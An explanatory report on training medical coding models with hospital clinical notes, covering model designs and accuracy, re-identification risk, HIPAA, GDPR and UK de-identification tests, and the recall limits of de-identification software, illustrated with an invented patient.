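# Re-identification and data governance for hospital clinical notes used to train medical coding models

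## What is a medical coding model, and why is it trained on patients' notes?

Medical coding is assigning standard diagnosis and procedure codes to a patient's visit or hospital stay. Hospitals need the codes to get paid, and health authorities use them to count diseases. A medical coding model is a program that reads clinical notes, the free text that staff write about a patient, and assigns the codes. Developers usually train such a model on a large collection of real notes that people have already coded. This raises a privacy problem because the notes describe real patients in detail and the training has little to do with those patients' own care.

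Most of the codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains. In the tenth revision, a code's first three characters give the category, and the later ones add detail such as cause, body site and severity (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2024, *A Unified Review of Deep Learning for Automated Medical Coding*). Countries adapt the list. The United States uses ICD-10-CM for diagnoses and ICD-10-PCS for procedures. Taiwan has adopted the 2014 edition of both, which has about 71,900 diagnosis codes and 78,500 procedure codes, according to *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025).

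### From the ward to the bill

Here is an invented discharge summary, the note that sums up a hospital stay. Neither the patient nor the town exists.

> **Name:** Ruth Calloway. **Medical record number:** 4471902.
> **Admitted:** 3 March 2025. **Discharged:** 6 March 2025.
> 58-year-old ferry pilot from Port Alder. Fell from a ladder at the Port Alder boatyard, landing on her right hand. X-ray: closed fracture, lower end of right radius. On 4 March Dr Imran Sethi performed open reduction and plate fixation. Known Wilson's disease; trientine continued on the ward. Blood pressure high on arrival, amlodipine increased. Home with her daughter.

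A human coder at the hospital reads this after Ms Calloway has left. Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, describe the procedure for American diagnosis codes: look the condition up in an alphabetical index, verify the candidate code in the full list, apply the rules of its chapter, and keep only conditions that affected the patient's care. For Ms Calloway the coder might arrive at six codes:

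- S52.501A, closed fracture of the lower end of the right radius, first phase of treatment
- W11.XXXA, fall from a ladder
- Y92.62, dock or shipyard as the place of the accident
- E83.01, Wilson's disease, a rare inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the body
- I10, high blood pressure
- 0PSH04Z, the operation on the radius

Wilson's disease and high blood pressure are on the list because staff treated both during the stay. The codes then go onto a claim. American providers must submit claims with standard codes to insurers to get reimbursed (Cook, Wyatt and colleagues, 2026, *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*).

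Coding by hand is slow. *A medical coding language model trained on clinical narratives* (Edin, Balaganeshan and colleagues, 2026) cites 7 to 8 minutes per case in Scotland and more than 30 minutes for an average American inpatient. It also cites a review of 32 studies that put the median accuracy of human coding at about 80% for the main diagnosis.

The coder's work also produces a training example, with the text of the summary as the input and the six codes as the correct output. Hospitals create these pairs every day as part of billing, so no one has to label data specially.

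### How a model turns a note into codes

The established design is a classifier. *Automated Clinical Coding for Outpatient Departments* (Schlegel, Kashyap and colleagues, 2023) describes its two main parts. A text encoder, often a fairly small language model, converts each word or word fragment into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. Label attention then weights the words in the note separately for each code, according to how much they matter to that code. For S52.501A, "fracture" and "right radius" should get the most weight, and for I10, "blood pressure" and "amlodipine" should.

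Let hᵢ be the vector for the i-th word and aᵢ(c) its attention weight for code c, with the weights for each code adding up to 1. The model represents the note for code c as the weighted sum v(c) = Σ aᵢ(c)hᵢ. It then computes the code's probability, p(c) = σ(w(c)·v(c) + b(c)), where the vector w(c) and the number b(c) are learned for that code and σ maps any value to the range from 0 to 1. The model assigns every code whose probability exceeds a threshold. Training compares the probabilities with the human coder's choices and adjusts all the learned numbers to reduce the difference.

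A newer approach fine-tunes a large language model to write the codes as text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, built each training example from an instruction, a discharge summary and the correct list of codes between two tags. The first stage of training penalised the model only for errors in the codes, not for errors in predicting the note. A second stage rewarded the model for the accuracy of its whole list.

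A classifier computes a probability for every code it was built with, including E83.01, for every patient. A language model has to generate the code itself, so it can leave out a rare code or produce one that does not exist.

Researchers score both kinds with F1. Suppose a model gives Ms Calloway five codes: the fracture, the operation, Wilson's disease, high blood pressure, and type 2 diabetes, which she does not have. Four of its five codes are right (precision 0.80), and it has found four of the six correct codes (recall 0.67). F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.73. Researchers average F1 over a whole test set in two ways. Micro-F1 pools every decision, so common codes such as I10 dominate. Macro-F1 is the mean of the scores for each code, so Wilson's disease counts as much as high blood pressure.

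Wang and colleagues tested both designs on the same notes from MIMIC-IV, an American research database. The best classifier reached a micro-F1 of 0.596 and a macro-F1 of 0.237, while the best fine-tuned language model reached 0.587 and 0.212. Without fine-tuning, the same small language models had a micro-F1 of 0.03 or less. The gap between micro-F1 and macro-F1 is more informative, because it means both designs do badly on most of the codes in the list.

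### Why real notes, and why so many

Most published work on coding models uses the MIMIC dataset, whose notes come from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The older version, MIMIC-III, covers critical care patients from 2001 to 2012, according to *Mimic-IV-ICD* (2023). The newer version also includes patients outside intensive care. PhysioNet, the repository that distributes MIMIC to approved researchers, lists 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients in the newer version, but coding researchers often use only the part with ICD-10 codes. The MIMIC counts below come from *Beyond ICD Codes* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the Danish figures from Edin and colleagues, and the Taipei figures from Schlegel and colleagues.

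| Dataset | Source of the records | Records | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Discharge summaries, critical care, Boston | 52,723 | 41,126 |
| MIMIC-IV, ICD-10 part | Discharge summaries, Boston | 122,304 | 65,675 |
| Danish study | Notes, drugs and laboratory results, all hospital specialties except adult psychiatry, eastern Denmark | 5.8 million | 1.8 million |
| Taipei study | Short outpatient notes, one hospital | over 7 million | about 555,000 |

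The records vary in length and number of codes. A MIMIC-IV summary has about 10,000 characters and 16 codes on average, according to Schlegel and colleagues, while a Taipei outpatient note has about 700 characters and three codes. A Danish record has about two codes.

Edin and colleagues trained the same classifier on increasingly large subsets of the Danish data and scored it on three-character disease categories. Increasing the number of patients from 50,000 to 1.8 million raised micro-F1 from 0.599 to 0.718 and macro-F1 from 0.256 to 0.473. Macro-F1 rose much further, so the extra patients helped most with uncommon conditions. Even with 1.8 million patients, the model never assigned a fifth of the categories, most of them rare. Rare codes have few training examples; in the Taipei data, half of the codes had five or fewer.

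A coding model needs varied notes as well as a large number of them. Doctors in Taipei often copied an earlier visit's text and codes into the new note. When Schlegel and colleagues removed these near-copies from the training data, cutting it from about 7.5 million notes to 2.4 million, the share of correct codes among the model's top five suggestions rose from 56% to 69%.

Hospitals also differ in how they write and code. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, fine-tuned a language model on summaries from one Taiwanese hospital. It scored 0.779 in live use there and 0.636 on notes from a second hospital with different documentation habits. Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, report a steeper fall for a classifier trained on MIMIC, from 0.50 on MIMIC notes to between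 0.11 and 0.30 on four sets of outpatient notes. Some of that drop reflects local conventions about what to code, which a model can't learn from MIMIC's Boston data, however much of it there is. A developer who wants a model to work at a given hospital therefore has a reason to ask for that hospital's notes.

Synthetic notes are the obvious substitute for patients' notes. Cook and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on synthetic notes alone and raised its F1 for exact diagnosis codes from 0.18 to 0.70. However, they also tested it only on synthetic notes, so the result doesn't show how well the model would handle the abbreviations and omissions in real ward notes. They also still needed real clinical documents for the patterns they used to generate the synthetic notes.

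### How well the models code now

General-purpose language models that nobody has fine-tuned for coding pose a more serious challenge to the need for notes. Wang and colleagues found near-zero scores when prompting small models, but Shing and colleagues prompted a much larger one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and its F1 on MIMIC-IV, averaged over notes, was 0.488, compared with 0.501 for a classifier trained on MIMIC. On the outpatient notes, adding a short written description of each source's coding habits, derived from 150 coded visits, raised the larger model's scores from 0.29–0.48 to 0.55–0.70. Such a description did not help on MIMIC.

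Yock and colleagues split the results by how rare the codes were. On codes with at most 100 training examples, their classifier scored 0.227, while a system that combined Claude Opus 4.6 with the official coding guidelines scored 0.560. The classifier did better on common codes, scoring 0.656 to the guideline system's 0.607. The guideline system scored below 0.03 on injuries and their external causes, the group that includes Ms Calloway's ladder and shipyard codes. Each test used only about 150 notes, and Yock and colleagues caution that newer releases of the models may perform differently.

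A usable coding model can therefore now be built without a large store of patients' notes, but training on one still seems to make a model more accurate on common codes and better suited to local habits. Dai and colleagues compared nine models at the hospital whose notes had trained them. Their fine-tuned language model performed best, but they did not test a large prompted model.

These scores do not show that a model can replace human coders. The Danish model matched the human coders' full set of categories in 54.6% of cases. For the most detailed codes, a version trained on a million patients scored a micro-F1 of 0.546 and a macro-F1 of only 0.101. In practice, people choose the codes with the help of the models' suggestions. In a 13-week randomised trial with ten certified coders, Dai and colleagues found that all three models they tested cut the time per record. One model saved the most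 time even though it was much less accurate than the best one.

The scores also somewhat understate how well the models perform, because they measure agreement with human coders, who miss codes. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, estimated that coders had missed up to 35% of the cases for the most frequent codes in MIMIC-III. Edin and colleagues checked 50 Danish records in which the model had found high blood pressure and the coder had not, and 37 explicitly mentioned it. Shing and colleagues compared two existing sets of codes, assigned by separate teams to the same 110 visits, and found that they overlapped by only 73%. An F1 of 0.7 may therefore be closer to the highest score achievable in practice than it looks.

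### Where a patient can be exposed

Ms Calloway's name and medical record number are direct identifiers because each identifies her on its own. Her age, job, town, Wilson's disease and the dates of her stay are quasi-identifiers, which identify her only in combination. Many people are 58, but there is almost certainly only one 58-year-old ferry pilot from Port Alder with Wilson's disease.

De-identification means removing or replacing such details. According to MIT's documentation, three underscores replace each identifying detail in MIMIC-IV's notes. After this, Ms Calloway's summary might lose her name, her record number, her surgeon's name, the town and the dates, but still describe a 58-year-old ferry pilot with Wilson's disease who fell from a ladder at a boatyard. The law determines how much must be removed; the American Safe Harbor method, for example, lists 18 kinds of identifier.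 De-identification reduces but does not eliminate the risk that someone will recognise the patient. Working out which person a de-identified record is about is called re-identification, and a neighbour who remembers the accident could probably re-identify Ms Calloway from this summary.

The codes attached to a note carry much of the same information as its text, so they can also help identify a patient. Even if every word of the summary were deleted, the codes E83.01, W11.XXXA and Y92.62 would still describe a person with Wilson's disease who fell from a ladder at a dock or shipyard. A tool that blanks out names in free text leaves those codes in place. Each note in MIMIC-IV also has patient and admission numbers that link it to the rest of the database, which holds measurements, orders, diagnoses, procedures and treatments, according to *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record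 dataset* (2023). Developers want more examples of rare diagnoses because classifiers have the fewest of them, but rare diagnoses also narrow the field of possible patients the most.

The trained model is the third place. Its parameters are fitted to real notes, and some of the patterns it learns are not medical. Edin and colleagues found that their model predicted heart failure codes from administrative details in the record when the clinical evidence was missing. Schlegel and colleagues trained their encoder on the wording of the notes themselves, by hiding words and having it predict them. When a hospital shares such a model, it shares patterns learned from the notes, though not the notes themselves.

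## When does the law stop treating a note as information about a patient?

Privacy laws protect information about identifiable people, so a hospital that makes its notes unidentifiable avoids most of their restrictions. Under American law, the hospital can either delete 18 listed kinds of identifier or have an expert find that the risk of identification is very small. Under European and British law, which has no such list, a note is personal data if someone could identify the patient by means that people are reasonably likely to use. The same edited version of Ms Calloway's discharge summary can therefore be de-identified in the United States and still be personal data in Europe.

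### Safe Harbor

The American health privacy law, HIPAA, covers protected health information (PHI), which is identifiable health information held by hospitals, insurers and the companies that work for them. Section 164.514 of the federal health regulations, *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* (eCFR), sets the tests for when information stops being PHI. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has issued guidance on how to apply these tests.

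Under the Safe Harbor method, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier for the patient and for the patient's relatives, employers and household members.

| Group | What the hospital must remove | In Ms Calloway's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Names | Ruth Calloway |
| Places | Every area smaller than a state, including street, city, county and most of the postcode | Port Alder |
| Dates and ages | Everything except the year in dates tied to the patient; exact ages over 89 | 3, 4 and 6 March |
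| Contact details | Telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses | None |
| Personal numbers | Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers | 4471902 |
| Objects | Vehicle identifiers; device identifiers and serial numbers | None, though the serial number of the plate in her wrist would count |
| Internet | Web addresses, IP addresses | None |
| Body | Biometric identifiers such as fingerprints; full-face photographs | None |
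| Everything else | Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code | Possibly "ferry pilot" |

Some of the items have detailed rules. The hospital must reduce dates, including those of laboratory tests, to the year, so "3 March 2025" becomes "2025". Ages up to 89 can stay, but the hospital must merge all higher ages into a category of 90 or older and hide dates that would reveal such an age. In HHS's example, a patient born in 1910 and treated in 2010 gets a birth year of "on or before 1920". The first three digits of an American five-digit postcode can stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. Otherwise they become 000. On figures from the 2000 census, 17 areas had too few people. The hospital must also remove fragments of identifiers, such as a patient's initials.

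The last group covers anything unique that the other 17 items miss. HHS's examples include a clinical trial record number, a barcode specific to one patient, and the occupation "current President of State University". An exception allows the hospital to assign a code that lets it trace the record back to the patient, provided that the code is not derived from information about the patient and the hospital does not disclose how to trace it.

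Besides removing the 18 items, the hospital must have no "actual knowledge" that someone could use what remains to identify the patient. HHS describes this as clear and direct knowledge and gives four examples: a note that mentions a former university president, a researcher who would recognise a relative's operations, a multiple birth that the hospital knows was in the news, and a recipient that the hospital knows has a way to identify the records. Knowing that researchers have published re-identification methods does not count, because HHS does not expect hospitals to assume that every recipient would use them.

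After Safe Harbor, Ms Calloway's summary could look like this:

> **Name:** [removed]. **Medical record number:** [removed].
> **Admitted:** 2025. **Discharged:** 2025.
> 58-year-old ferry pilot from [removed]. Fell from a ladder at the [removed] boatyard, landing on her right hand. X-ray: closed fracture, lower end of right radius. In 2025 Dr Imran Sethi performed open reduction and plate fixation. Known Wilson's disease; trientine continued on the ward. Blood pressure high on arrival, amlodipine increased. Home with her daughter.

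The surgeon's name is still in the note because the rule does not explicitly require hospitals to remove the names of doctors and other staff. The hospital would have to remove the name of the patient's daughter, but could keep the word "daughter".

It is harder to say whether "ferry pilot" can stay. If a newspaper had reported the accident and the hospital knew, the summary would resemble HHS's multiple-birth example and fail the test. Otherwise, the answer depends on what the hospital has concluded, which is how HHS defines actual knowledge. Yet in several of its examples HHS writes that the hospital "must have concluded" that the patient was identifiable, so it is unclear how far a hospital can rely on not having looked. This matters for a training set of several hundred thousand summaries, because no one is likely to reread them all after software has cleaned them.

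If the summary passes, it is no longer PHI. The privacy rule then does not limit who may receive it or for what purpose, and the hospital does not need a contract with the recipient. HHS acknowledges that a very small risk of identification remains. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, thinks the method cannot protect privacy as well as claimed. In Stanford HAI's *De-Identifying Medical Patient Data Doesn’t Protect Our Privacy* (2021), Shah criticised continued reliance on a list of identifiers chosen in the 1990s and pointed out that companies freely buy and sell the resulting data.

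### Expert Determination

The second American method relies on an expert's judgment instead of a list. The expert must have suitable statistical or scientific knowledge and must determine that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient, using the information alone or with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results that justify this conclusion, and the hospital must show them to HHS on request. The rule requires no particular degree and sets no numerical threshold for "very small".

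HHS suggests that experts ask three questions about each detail:

- **Is it stable?** A birth date never changes, while a blood sugar reading varies from test to test.
- **Does it also appear in a source that carries names?** Birth and voter registers contain demographic details, but few outsiders can see laboratory results.
- **Does it set the patient apart?** Year of birth, sex and a three-digit postcode together are unique for about 0.04% of Americans. Full birth date, sex and a five-digit postcode are unique for more than half.

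Ms Calloway's Wilson's disease is lifelong and distinctive. Suppose her state has 6 million people. At the commonly cited rate of about one case per 30,000, some 200 of them would have the disease. If their ages were spread evenly from 0 to 79, two or three would be 58, and about one of those would be a woman. The Safe Harbor version still contains her age and disease, and the word "her" reveals her sex. Her occupation would almost certainly distinguish her from anyone else who matched.

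According to HHS, a unique record makes her identifiable under the American test only if the recipient also has a source that carries names and a way to match it to the record. No public register lists people with Wilson's disease, but a recipient who lives near Port Alder might know her. The expert therefore has to consider who will receive the notes. The same notes could pass the test if they go to a university team that has agreed not to identify anyone, but fail if they are published on the internet.

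If the risk is too high, the expert can delete details, make them vaguer or change them slightly, then reassess the risk. "Ferry pilot" might become "transport worker", and "58" might become "55 to 59". A common target is k-anonymity, which requires each record to match at least k people on the details a recipient could plausibly use. HHS does not prescribe a value for k. Some experts put an expiry date on their findings because computing power and the supply of other data change.

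### The limited data set

American law also recognises a partly de-identified form, the limited data set, which is still PHI. The hospital removes 16 kinds of direct identifier, including names, street addresses and medical record numbers, but can keep full dates, the town, the state and the whole postcode. The list has no catch-all for other unique details. Ms Calloway's summary would lose her name and record number but keep nearly everything else, including Port Alder and the dates of her stay.

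A hospital can share this version only for research, public health or health care operations, and only under a data use agreement, a contract that limits what the recipient may do with the data. The recipient must promise, among other things, not to identify or contact the patients.

### The European test

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Its preamble explains how to decide whether someone is identifiable. One must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out", in the wording of the equivalent text for EU institutions quoted in Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025). Singling out means picking one person's record out from the rest. The test covers means available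 to the controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, or to another person. Cost, time and available technology affect which means are reasonably likely to be used, so a note that nobody could realistically trace today may become traceable later.

The GDPR distinguishes pseudonymised data from anonymous data, though an American hospital might call both de-identified. Pseudonymised data can be tied to a person again using information kept separately, such as a table that matches code numbers to names. Data are anonymous when nobody could tie them to a person by means reasonably likely to be used. Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* that only anonymous data fall outside the regulation.

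Suppose a European hospital produced the Safe Harbor version of Ms Calloway's summary, gave it a random code and kept the table linking the code to her name. American law expressly permits this for de-identified notes. Under the GDPR, however, the summary would be pseudonymised data, which are still personal data for the hospital. Destroying the table would probably not change that as long as the hospital kept the original record, because it could still find her by searching its files for a patient with Wilson's disease and a broken wrist in 2025.

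### When one holder can identify the patient and another cannot

A company that receives the summary without the table is in a different position from the hospital. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this kind of situation in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about a failed bank, on 4 September 2025.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. According to Stalla-Bourdillon's *Between nuance and caution*, the comments had first been filtered and grouped to remove duplicates, and Deloitte had no access to the data linking them to the people who wrote them. Some of those people complained that the SRB had not told them about the transfer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how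 EU institutions handle personal data, agreed with them. A lower court then annulled the supervisor's decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) summarises the ruling in three points:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, without any further analysis of its content or purpose.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. If pseudonymisation really does prevent a recipient from identifying the people concerned, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
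- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the position of the organisation that collects the data, at the time of collection. The SRB therefore had this duty whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

The court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back without declaring the comments anonymous for Deloitte. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the provisions at issue have counterparts in the GDPR, so the reasoning should apply to hospitals too.

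For coding models, the second point means that the same file of notes can be personal data for the hospital but not for the developer. This holds only if the developer cannot undo the pseudonymisation, which is harder to ensure with discharge summaries than it was with the bank comments. Deloitte could not tell whether a comment came from one person or several. A discharge summary describes one person's illness, injury and work in detail, so a developer might identify Ms Calloway from the text without seeing the table of codes. The answer can also differ between developers, because one that handles insurance claims from the same region has far more data to match the summary against.

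The third point does little to reduce hospitals' obligations. Even if the notes are anonymous for the developer, the hospital must still treat them as personal data when it decides what to tell patients.

### The proposal to change the European definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person concerned, even if another organisation can. The Commission presented this as a way to take account of the court's case law on pseudonymised data, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

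Data protection authorities objected to the change. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The disagreement is partly about whether the proposal restates the September ruling or goes beyond it. The court's answer depended on the circumstances of each case, while the Commission wanted a general rule in the definition itself.

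The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were divided. A Council draft from February 2026 deleted the new definition. In August, Germany and Sweden still wanted to exclude information from the law when an organisation can't identify the person, while Portugal wanted no change (Tar, 2026, *Trio of EU countries differ over personal data definition in Digital Omnibus*). A compromise text of 3 September left the general definition unchanged but added that pseudonymised data are not personal for an organisation that can't identify the individual (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*).

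The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The position keeps the current definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. A Council working paper describes one way to do this, in which a new Article 29a would move the "means reasonably likely" test from the preamble into the law itself, and the board of European data protection authorities would issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation is good enough.

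None of this is law yet. When the Council announced its position, the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own, and negotiations between the two can begin only once it has. According to *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), the changes were still being planned in mid-November. The outcome may matter less for notes as detailed as Ms Calloway's, because under any of these texts, a summary of her notes would stop counting as information about her only if the developer could not identify her from the summary itself.

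### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's definition of personal data when it left the EU, so the British test also depends on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. The British regulator recommends checking this by imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who starts with no prior knowledge and wants to identify someone in the data. The intruder can search the internet, consult public records and ask around, but has no specialist hacking skills and does not break the law.

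Such a person might look for ferry pilots on a professional networking site and then search local news and social media for a fall at a boatyard. If these searches would probably identify Ms Calloway, the summary is not anonymous. British courts may take *EDPS v SRB* into account, but it does not bind them, because the court decided it after the UK had left the EU.

### Where the tests part

The table below applies the American and European tests to four versions of the summary. In each case, the hospital keeps the original record and the developer receives only the version shown.

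| Version of the summary | United States | EU, for the hospital | EU, for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | PHI | Personal data | Personal data |
| Limited data set, with dates and Port Alder | PHI | Personal data | Almost certainly personal data |
| Safe Harbor version | De-identified, unless the hospital has actual knowledge or "ferry pilot" falls under the catch-all | Personal data | Depends on whether the developer could identify her |
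| "Adult with a broken wrist, treated by operation" | De-identified | Probably anonymous | Probably anonymous |

The tests differ most on the Safe Harbor version. Safe Harbor depends mainly on whether the hospital has removed certain identifiers, while the European test depends on what someone could do with what is left. Hallaj and colleagues count occupation, diagnosis codes and procedure codes as quasi-identifiers, and note that some quasi-identifiers can remain after Safe Harbor. Expert Determination is closer to the European test because it takes into account combinations of details and outside sources. But it covers only the anticipated recipient, so an expert's finding does not settle the note's status for a European hospital that holds the original.

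American law is stricter about patients who have died. HIPAA protects their information for 50 years after death, whereas the GDPR and the UK GDPR cover only living people. Some EU countries add their own rules for the dead. Hospital collections contain many notes about patients who have since died.

### Why the list fits free text badly

The 18 identifiers are easiest to remove from a table. A billing database has one column for names and another for admission dates, and the hospital can delete or shorten the entries in each. HHS's worked examples are small tables of age, sex, postcode and diagnosis. Safe Harbor also applies to free text, but the hospital first has to find the identifiers, and the meaning of a phrase may not be clear. HHS gives the example of "5/97", which could be a date or a ratio. It also considers a note containing only the words "Newark, NJ", which could be the patient's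 home, a previous clinic or the scene of a car accident, and concludes that the hospital may leave them in. In Ms Calloway's summary, "Port Alder" is both her home and the site of her accident, so removing the first mention would achieve little if the second stayed.

Local shorthand is another difficulty. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) found building names, pager numbers and abbreviations such as "TCH" for the hospital itself in notes from Texas Children's Hospital. An outsider may not recognise these as identifying, and the list does not mention hospital or building names. Palacios and colleagues argue that the catch-all covers them, because a named specialist facility, a rare diagnosis and a date of treatment can together identify a patient. HHS's guidance does not say this directly, and it states that hospitals need not remove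 the names of care providers, which makes it less certain that a clinic's name must be removed.

The list also treats each item separately, but a combination of details can identify a patient. Suppose Ms Calloway's summary had one more line: "Copper levels to be checked at Tarnhouse Liver Clinic." It would then contain a rare disease, a named clinic and an unusual occupation, none of which is on the list by name. Whether the catch-all applies to "ferry pilot" depends on the place, since a large port may employ dozens of pilots and Port Alder perhaps two. The clinic may treat hundreds of people, but very few of them can be ferry pilots with Wilson's disease.

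Expert Determination and the European test take such combinations into account, but someone has to notice them. An expert assessing a table can count how many people share each combination of age, sex and postcode. A discharge summary has no fixed columns, and a particular reader could recognise the patient from any phrase in it, including the boatyard, the ladder or the daughter at home.

Deleting "Wilson's disease" would remove much of the risk, but only if trientine, a drug for the disease, and the code E83.01 were deleted too. A coding model could then learn nothing about Wilson's disease from the summary.

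## How are notes de-identified, and how much gets missed?

Hospitals hold too many notes for people to clean by hand, so they use software to find identifying details and delete or replace them. In recent tests, the better tools found about 95% to 99% of the identifiers. But a discharge summary can contain dozens, so even a tool that finds 99% of them may leave at least one in a large share of summaries. The tools also mistakenly delete medical content that a coding model needs to assign the right codes.

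### From the original note to the cleaned one

The software first searches the text for identifiers. In Ms Calloway's summary it should find eight: her name, her record number, her surgeon's name, three dates and two mentions of Port Alder. It then classifies each as a name, number, date or place, because each type needs a different replacement. It also has to recognise that "Wilson" in "Wilson's disease" is part of the disease's name, not an identifier.

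The next step is to remove or replace what it found. The simplest method is to leave a blank, as in MIMIC-IV with its three underscores. The alternative is a surrogate, a realistic substitute of the same type. Posada, Datta and Desai (2026), in *TIDE 2.0*, describe an open-source tool from Stanford that inserts surrogates. If a tool of this kind overlooked one identifier in Ms Calloway's summary, the result might begin like this:

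> **Name:** Helen Marsh. **Medical record number:** 8820357.
> **Admitted:** 12 April 2025. **Discharged:** 15 April 2025.
> 58-year-old ferry pilot from Wexcombe. Fell from a ladder at the Port Alder boatyard, landing on her right hand. X-ray: closed fracture, lower end of right radius. On 13 April Dr Paul Renner performed open reduction and plate fixation.

The tool missed the second "Port Alder", but a reader can't tell which of the two towns is real, or whether either is. If the tool had used blanks instead of substitutes, Port Alder would be the only place name in the note and obviously real. This protection is weaker if the reader knows which substitutes the tool uses. TIDE 2.0 draws its substitute names from a fixed list, so anyone with the list could pick out a name that isn't on it.

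The tool moved all of Ms Calloway's dates forward by 40 days. Her operation still falls on the day after her admission, which matters to researchers who study how illnesses develop. Each patient gets a different shift, which TIDE 2.0 calculates from the patient's identity and a secret key. The same patient's dates therefore move by the same amount in every note, and the hospital needs no table of shifts. The key also determines the surrogates, so changing it prevents anyone from using them to link a new release to an old one. However, someone who learns one true date, perhaps from a newspaper report of the accident, can work out the shift and recover all the patient's other dates.

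Finally, someone should check a sample of the cleaned notes. If a reviewer reads n notes and finds no missed identifiers, the true share of notes with one is probably below 3/n, a standard rule of thumb for 95% confidence. A clean sample of 300 therefore shows only that the share is probably below about 1%. In a collection the size of MIMIC-IV, that could still mean more than 3,000 summaries with missed identifiers. Reading notes is also slow, and Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, cite a measurement of 87 seconds for a person to de-identify one.

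Human reviewers also miss identifiers. Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, had two clinicians mark the identifiers in British hospital records. One clinician found 98.6% of the identifiers the other had marked, and every disagreement arose because one of them had overlooked something.

### Rules, trained taggers and language models

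The oldest kind of de-identification tool uses rules and dictionaries. Philter and deid are well-known examples. A rule might treat any number in the form 03/04/2025 as a date, and a dictionary might list common surnames, towns and hospitals. Hospitals can run these tools on ordinary computers and see exactly why a tool removed a word. They are less reliable with misspellings, names that aren't on their lists, and names that are also ordinary words.

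A trained tagger is a fairly small language model that learned from notes in which people marked the identifiers. It labels each word using the words around it, so it can recognise an unfamiliar surname after "Dr". Its accuracy depends on how closely new notes resemble the ones it learned from.

Large language models can de-identify notes with only written instructions and perhaps a few examples. A hospital can run one on its own computers or, if its contracts and the law allow it, send the notes to a company that hosts one. Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SHIELD* that processing all of Stanford's clinical text with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash would cost about $694,000. They instead used Gemini to label some 13,000 notes and trained a small tagger on those labels. The tagger runs inside the hospital, but its average recall across nine types of identifier was 0.81, compared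 with 0.90 for Gemini.

The small models are also faster. Zambare and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on 1,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. It processed about 2,000 words a second, with a recall of 0.99 and a precision (the share of removed text that was identifying) of 0.99. A prompted model with 70 billion parameters processed ten words a second, with a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.75. The comparison is biased in BERT's favour because the same program generated the fake identifiers in its training and test notes.

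Developers combine tools because different tools miss different identifiers. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin (2026) measured this on nursing notes during development. A language model running on a single workstation found 95.6% of the identifiers, and a trained tagger found 87.0%. Removing everything that either one flagged raised recall to 98.7%, mostly because the tagger recovered place names, but lowered precision to 57%, from 88% for the language model alone. In *Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes*, Moore, Ranisau and colleagues (2023) found that adding a trained tagger to a rule-based tool raised recall on all six of their datasets.

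Burkin tried to regain precision by having the language model review the identifiers it had just found, but the model rejected about a quarter of the genuine ones.

### Why 99% recall still leaves many notes exposed

If a de-identification tool finds each identifier with probability r, independently of the others, it removes all n identifiers from a note with probability rⁿ. The chance that at least one remains is therefore 1 − rⁿ. For 20 identifiers and 99% recall, that is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

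Twenty identifiers per note is a realistic number. The notes in i2b2 2014, a widely used American test collection, contain 20.9 on average, according to *TIDE 2.0*. The discharge summaries that Burkin used for the final test contain about 59.

| Recall | Notes with at least one miss, 20 identifiers each | Notes with at least one miss, 59 identifiers each |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 64% | 95% |
| 99% | 18% | 45% |
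| 99.9% | 2% | 6% |

If the rates in the middle column held for MIMIC-IV, about 60,000 of its 331,794 discharge summaries would contain at least one missed identifier at 99% recall, and about 6,600 would at 99.9%.

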